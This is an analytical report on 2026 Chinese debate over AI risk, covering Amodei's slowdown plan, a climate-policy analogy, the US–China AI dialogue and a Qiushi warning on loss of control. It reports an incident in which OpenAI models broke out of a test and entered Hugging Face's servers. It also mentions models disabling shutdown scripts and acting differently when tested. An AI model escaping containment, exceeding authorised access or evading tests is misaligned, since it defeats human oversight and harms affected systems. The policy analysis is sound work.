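In *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, a DoNews column from 16 September, She Zongming compares superintelligence to the secret manual in a famous martial arts novel, over which fighters kill one another. The master Wang Chongyang wins the manual in a contest, seals it away and forbids his own students to use it. She Zongming thinks the fear of superintelligence is well founded, but argues that Wang could settle the matter because everyone respected him, he didn't make money from the manual and the rival schools accepted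 him as a judge, and that Amodei falls far short of him on these points.

The evidence on ordinary readers is weaker. The Zhihu and Xiaohongshu users who dismissed Amodei that month were responding to the blog post by DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu, so their comments show that Amodei had a poor reputation with them, but not that they had read and rejected his plan.

### Chinese support for slowing down

None of the experts in the two *Global Times* articles supported a slowdown. But Chinese scientists had backed stricter limits before Amodei did. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi had signed the 2025 call for a conditional ban along with Xue.

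Amodei's plan also resembles Chinese work in its use of checkpoints, where a developer must prove that its safeguards match a model's new abilities before continuing. If a model can break out of most test environments, for example, its developer would have to show that the model has almost no tendency to escape. The red zone in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework works similarly. A Chinese official could adopt such a rule as a domestic idea without accepting anything Amodei says about chips.

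The government has slowed AI products before. According to CNA, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules. The wait held up the release of models rather than their development, so it is a precedent for longer testing but not for a limit on self-improvement.

Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" would be China choosing not to slow down, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Sheehan told Thompson that this dilemma is real, but doubted that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over the other. If he is right, both countries could take more time than their leaders imply in their speeches.

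### The climate comparison

Two weeks before Amodei's essay, Kyle Chan, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology and industry, suggested how Beijing might come to take large AI risks more seriously. In *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026), he argues that Chinese leaders have to see AI safety as a domestic priority and not as a foreign demand. He draws on how they changed their minds about climate change.

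China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but resisted binding limits on its emissions for many years. Its factories were growing so fast that demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20% at peak times. Some commentators spoke of a Western "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋) to hold back China's development, which sounds much like the "Cold War playbook" of 2026.

Chan considers a four-year study by twelve government agencies a turning point. Published in 2006, it concluded that climate change was already threatening China's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its Five-Year Plan, and talk of a conspiracy faded, possibly in part because of censorship. Chan concludes that officials can come to take AI risks seriously in the same way, without believing that superintelligence is near.

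His own chronology shows a limit to this hope. In 2007, a year after the study, President Hu Jintao still said that rich countries should cut emissions first and that development was the priority for poorer ones. Beijing had recognised the danger at home but kept resisting foreign demands. Similarly, on 14 September 2026, version 3.0 of the safety framework warned of AI escaping human control, while the Foreign Ministry rejected Amodei's "fearmongering". Making AI safety a domestic priority may lead to Chinese rules long before an international agreement.

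The comparison with climate policy also fails because the incentives differ. Solar panels and electric cars reduced China's dependence on imported oil and became major industries, so climate policy and economic growth could support each other. Tests for deceptive AI are unlikely to earn as much, and a slowdown would delay the benefits the government expects from AI. The West also wanted China to adopt clean technology, whereas Amodei wants to deny it advanced chips.

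China also has less power to reduce the danger from AI than the danger from climate change. As the largest emitter of carbon dioxide, it could reduce the climate danger considerably by changing its own behaviour. But the most capable AI systems are American, and Chinese restraint would not prevent one of them from escaping control. The climate precedent is still less encouraging because 18 years passed between the founding of the climate panel and the 2006 study.

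Chan's idea works best for dangers that Chinese agencies can already study. For instance, they could estimate what an attack like the one on Hugging Face would do to China's banks and power grid. People could take that estimate seriously without believing in superintelligence or trusting Amodei.

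## How superintelligence entered official Chinese language

Ten days after the Foreign Ministry rejected Amodei's "fearmongering", President Xi arrived in the United States for a state visit, and he and President Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Washington called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing kept the term "AI". In November *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival during an "intelligence explosion".

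### One dialogue with two names

Trump suggested "superintelligence" as a new name for AI at the United Nations on 22 September. He thought "artificial" could make people believe something isn't real, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). A week later he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to produce a legal definition, as ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. In official American usage, the term now covers everything previously called AI, including chatbots that draft emails.

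On 26 September, China's Foreign Ministry said that it respected the new term "super intelligence" and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Neither statement commits Beijing to using the term. Two days later, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

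The table compares the two accounts of the agreement, based on Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* and China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | The same |
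| Incidents | A channel between the two governments | The same |
| Dangers mentioned | Agents that nobody can control; cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups | Misuse and abuse of AI |
| Role of the United Nations | – | Central |
| November session | The first talks | The "next exchange" |

The two governments agree on what they set up. They name different dangers, but those entries come from separate remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and by Xi, so the difference may mean little. Earlier that month, Guo had himself called for safeguards against losing control of AI.

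Beijing also had a linguistic reason to keep its own name. In Chinese, 超级智能 still means an AI far more capable than people. A "超级智能 dialogue" would have sounded like talks about machines that don't exist yet, but the two governments also wanted to discuss existing AI. Beijing's choice of name therefore doesn't show that it refused to discuss superintelligence, nor would adopting Trump's term have shown that it believed in it.

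The idea of superintelligence had already appeared in official and semi-official Chinese texts before the summit, which mainly gave the word a second meaning. On 9 January the *People's Daily* published a conversation with Zeng Yi, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligent AI"). In September a report linked to the Cyberspace Administration covered catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, according to Samm Sacks (2026), a China specialist at the American think tank New America. She described the report in a *Financial Times* column that the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic.

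The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao disputed that current AI deserves such a name. He argued in a policy journal that new terminology does nothing about AI's weak economic results, and that the productivity gains stay with software developers and data centre operators. He also cited Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know more than they can put into words, to argue that today's models handle only repetitive tasks that someone can spell out. ChinaTechNews presents this as a reply to Trump's order. His argument is about usefulness, and a system that disappoints factory owners could still be dangerous in a cyberattack.

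### When a model's behaviour is an incident

Liu Chong of CICIR, the think tank with close ties to the national security authorities, has proposed an agenda for the talks. He wants the two countries to agree on terms for AI risks and on graded responses instead of a fixed red line. He also wants disclosure by American companies. One question he raises is when a model's behaviour counts as a security incident.

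As Xi arrived in the United States, two researchers at Tsinghua University raised a similar problem in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Sun Chenghao suggested that the governments name the departments responsible and clarify which incidents require notification. Zhou Bo wanted a crisis mechanism with clear conditions for one side to contact the other.

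The first obstacle is the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security", so the term 安全事件 ("*anquan* incident") covers both a malfunction and a break-in. Without a shared definition, an American could decide that a malfunctioning agent falls outside the channel's scope, while a Chinese counterpart expects a call about it.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows why a definition can't rest on behaviour alone. OpenAI had asked its models to find and exploit security flaws, and had lowered their safety restrictions to see how far they could get, but it had ruled out direct internet access. Exploiting a flaw was therefore a success inside the test and a breach outside it, although the model did much the same thing in both places. A workable definition has to depend on whether anyone had authorised the action and whether it affected systems outside the test.

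In an invented scheme with three levels, the rules might look like this.

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model disables a shutdown script inside a sealed test | The developer records the event and informs its own government |
| 2 | A model leaves its test environment but does no damage | Experts from both countries exchange technical details within days |
| 3 | A model enters outside systems without permission | Officials use the incident channel at once |

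Under these rules, the July attack would have started at level 2 and risen to level 3 when the models entered Hugging Face's servers. Both companies have American operations, but Beijing would still have had reason to want a call, because developers around the world, including Chinese ones, publish their models on the platform.

But Hugging Face discovered only an intrusion, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source days later. Until then, nobody could have reported it as an AI incident, however well the two governments had defined the term. This is the best argument for Liu's third demand, because only the developer has the records that connect an attack to its model. The argument applies equally to Chinese developers, who publish few of their own test results.

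Graded levels also let an official who must choose between level 2 and level 3 pick the less embarrassing one, which is a drawback compared with the red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. The governments could limit this by fixing a few triggers in advance, such as assigning every unauthorised entry into a hospital or power grid to the top level.

American experts who discussed the dialogue in October had similarly modest aims. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model because the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He preferred standards and guidelines. Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents already public. Matt Sheehan wanted technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test, and how to build test environments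 that contain them. These exchanges wouldn't require either country to restrain its developers, so they could begin before the two sides agree on what to report.

### The article in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met again, *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's (2026) article *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). The byline gives no rank or office, and Qing Yuan (青原) may be a pen name, so the article's authority comes mainly from the journal.

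Most of the article is about international politics. Its first part describes four challenges: technology that keeps changing by itself, risks that cross borders, an unequal distribution of AI, and disagreement over values. According to World Bank figures cited by Qing Yuan, a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital.

The warning comes under the second challenge. Qing Yuan begins with forged recordings of politicians and AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, then turns to autonomous weapons, whose misjudgements could make a conflict escalate quickly. The next sentence, introduced as "more alarming still" (更令人警惕的是), makes three claims:

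- Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints.
- In the course of an intelligence explosion, AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect.
- This may even lead to major *anquan* risks that threaten human survival (威胁人类生存).

Only the first is a claim about the present. Qing Yuan presents the other two as possibilities, without a date or a probability.

Qing Yuan then writes that all these risks spread quickly across borders, so no country can handle them alone. The danger of extinction thus supports a case for global governance that Beijing was already making. In the second part, Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" for treating AI too broadly as a security matter, imposing export controls and forming small clubs outside the UN. "Individual countries" unmistakably refers to the United States, and the criticism resembles the official replies to Amodei.

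The warning could be sincere even when used this way, because a government that fears runaway AI would also want other countries to cooperate. But an editor could approve the sentence because it helped the argument, without having thought much about intelligence explosions.

### The remedies

Eleven days later, the journal's website published the remedies again in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System"). They fall under four headings:

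- **Technology.** Countries should develop and share tools that identify risks, trace software flaws and detect deepfakes.
- **Flexible rules.** Each country should choose its own form of regulation and leave industry room to experiment, within safety red lines that nobody may cross.
- **Capacity.** Developing countries should get computing power and training, and all countries should hold long-term talks on autonomous weapons, algorithms and data.
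- **Trust.** Governments should start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and move on to harder ones.

The second group includes monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which could help against an AI that escapes control. None of the four calls for slower development or a limit on self-improvement, and none specifies the red lines.

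Starting with easy subjects also fits the warning poorly. An intelligence explosion would by definition be fast, and a joint flood-warning system gives neither government any practice in checking a model's goals. Leaving the hard subjects for later makes sense when trust is scarce and the danger is not urgent. If Qing Yuan considered an explosion likely within a few years, the article would need to propose a quicker route to them.

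The website's version leaves out the sentence on human survival, but this is not evidence that the sentence had become a problem. The editors cut the entire first and second parts, including the uncontroversial passages on inequality, and linked to the full article.

### *Baofa* and *baozha*

Qing Yuan's term for the intelligence explosion is 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*). *Baofa* means to burst out or erupt, and Chinese speakers use it for volcanoes, epidemics and sudden growth. Some translators prefer *baozha* (爆炸), the word for a bomb's explosion. The Singaporean newspaper The Business Times used *zhineng baozha* in the headline of an AI-assisted translation, *人类尚未为即将到来的智能爆炸做好准备* ("Humanity Is Not Prepared for the Coming Intelligence Explosion").

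Some Chinese readers therefore understand Qing Yuan's phrase as a looser "intelligence burst", according to *Trump on superintelligence* by Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs, 2026). They take the sentence to mean that AI may acquire unexpected goals while its abilities grow rapidly for any reason, whereas in the technical reading the growth comes from recursive self-improvement.

The article's context favours the technical reading, though not decisively. Earlier in the same part, Qing Yuan writes that AI can "iterate autonomously" and that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, which make their future abilities hard to predict. Qing Yuan therefore probably uses *zhineng baofa* to mean a self-reinforcing rise in intelligence. But "iterate autonomously" is also vague, and Qing Yuan never explains how one generation of AI would build the next.

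English translators face another choice because Chinese has no articles. "In *the* intelligence explosion" would suggest that one is coming or has begun, while "in *an* intelligence explosion" leaves this open. The Chinese words for "may" apply to the unexpected goals and the threat to survival, not to the explosion. A careful translation should not turn the sentence into a forecast. Under any of these readings, Qing Yuan warns that AI could threaten human survival.

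### The journal's view or the Party's

According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The standards committee TC260 had already mentioned risks to human survival in September, but a technical committee has much less political standing than the Central Committee's journal.

According to jacquesthibs, others may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Several other texts from the Party press support this reading.

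The same issue and column that carried Qing Yuan's article also included *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* ("In the Age of AI, Mental Abilities Are Even More Precious"), by the philosopher Zhou Guoping (2026). Zhou describes AI as a machine that people made, not a new species. He sees no clear sign that it will become conscious, and imagines that an AI in Galileo's time would have insisted that the sun goes around the earth and found Galileo guilty. His view of consciousness doesn't contradict Qing Yuan, because a system doesn't need to be conscious to pursue an unintended goal. But he also writes that people determine whether AI does good or evil, which is hard to reconcile with an AI that develops its own goals. Since the editors printed the two articles together, they probably weren't announcing a new Party line on existential risk.

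Other Party authors had dismissed such fears earlier in the year. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026) called panic about machines replacing people a misconception that could lead to strategic misjudgement. His essay, published in *Qiushi*'s sister magazine *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿), opened the collection *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Need What?"). Wang Weiguang, president of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, concluded that humanity can create AI and will surely be able to control it, in an article Cowhig translates in *2026: Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*.

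The language did not immediately spread after November either. On 1 December the *People's Daily* published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Accelerating the Construction of a Safe and Controllable System for AI Development") by Zhang Hongshi (2026), president and Party secretary of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang mentions systems that get out of control, but treats the resulting dangers as matters of public safety and ethics. He writes nothing about an intelligence explosion or human survival. His proposals are more practical than Qing Yuan's, and include audits of high-risk systems and people who can take over when a system fails.

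Zhang's article shows that the new wording had not become obligatory. Officials and scholars usually repeat a formula once the leadership adopts it, as both Zhang and Qing Yuan repeat Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control. But one article by a provincial scholar can't show that the leadership rejected the warning, and two weeks is a short time for a phrase to spread.

The evidence therefore better supports reading the passage as the journal's own view than as a change of policy, but that reading is compatible with Sheehan's point. *Qiushi*'s editors evidently considered it acceptable to write that AI could threaten human survival, and Chinese scientists and officials who want to say the same can now cite the Party's own journal. The same warning in a speech by Xi, a Central Committee decision or a binding regulation would be a stronger sign of a policy shift.

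Qing Yuan warns both that people could use AI to tear society apart and that AI could escape human control, and calls the loss of control more alarming. This complicates a popular description of Beijing's fears. In September, The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argued that Beijing worried less about rogue agents than about people using AI to tear society apart, which was a fair description of State Security Minister Chen Yixin's essay. The day after the *Qiushi* article, Sacks wrote more broadly that anyone who views Chinese policy only through state security misses the variety of opinions within the country.

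### Whether the argument came from the West

Qing Yuan's reasoning will be familiar to readers of Western essays. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, so in the broadest sense the idea is Western. But Gao Wen and his co-authors had made much the same argument in China in 2021, so Qing Yuan need not have taken it from a foreign text.

The journal's website offers better evidence about the people around it. On 24 July it published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who Will Take the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?") by Zhong Yan (2026). The article retells the attack on Hugging Face and compares OpenAI's models to exam candidates who climb out of the room and search the teacher's office for the answers. It then explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up the earth to do so.

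Zhong also cites Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%, here as the chance of a complete loss of control, and Elon Musk's warning that AI could threaten human survival, but also quotes the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks people project their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, and criticises American policy for putting too little emphasis on safety.

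Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming are credited both with editing Zhong's article and with planning the November version of Qing Yuan's remedies. At least some of the website's staff therefore knew the Western arguments well before the *Qiushi* article appeared. The ideas could plausibly have reached the printed article through them, but neither editor is known to have worked on it, and Qing Yuan names no Western thinker.

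The attack could also explain the change of tone between Yang's essay in June and Zhong's in July. A scientist or official who had never read Bostrom could look at agents breaking out of a test and conclude that stronger ones might be harder to stop. Qing Yuan's first claim, that models already show signs of escaping human constraints, could have been made without reading a foreign essay. The step from that claim to human extinction is more likely to have been borrowed.

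Sheehan's method of tracing distinctive wording could help with this step. The phrase for "goals that differ from human expectations" (与人类预期不一致的目标) is specific enough to search for in earlier Chinese texts, along with *zhineng baofa*. Finding the wording in a Chinese translation of Bostrom or Amodei, and hardly anywhere else, would suggest borrowing, while earlier use by Chinese scientists would suggest a domestic source. Interviewing Qing Yuan would be quicker, but someone writing anonymously for a Party journal is unlikely to agree.

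### The Shenzhen meeting

Xi and Trump met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In a speech there the same day, Trump said the United States led the world in "SI". He called the technology almost entirely good, with some bad elements that needed careful handling, and promised to oppose any "globalist" regulation that would restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026).

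The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Bessent added that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, jacquesthibs reports. Trump's remark doesn't necessarily contradict the speech, since he could reject rules from a global body and still accept limits he negotiates with Xi. But he didn't explain what the guardrails would restrict, and Bessent's description of human involvement is as vague as the one in China's arms control white paper.

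According to jacquesthibs, China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. The satirical blogger therandomarchivist writes in *Sex sells, fellas* that, in this record, Xi called for international cooperation to keep AI "under human control". Satire is a poor source on diplomacy, but Xi has used this phrase since 2023. It expresses a goal both presidents could support, but doesn't confirm Trump's account of a joint agreement.

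If the two sides did agree on military decisions, they made progress on a subject that Qing Yuan had just described as blocked by distrust, and did so without first addressing climate warnings and disaster relief. An agreement between two presidents fits Washington's preference for bilateral deals better than Beijing's call for the United Nations to lead, although Guo had called the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance.

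It remains unclear whether the dialogue's own November session took place. Trump and Bessent described what the two presidents had agreed at their meeting, not a working session of officials and technical experts. In October Sheehan had said that such a session could usefully produce a commitment to continue structured talks and a way to communicate about AI incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible. It is also unclear whether "joint guardrails" would include either of them.
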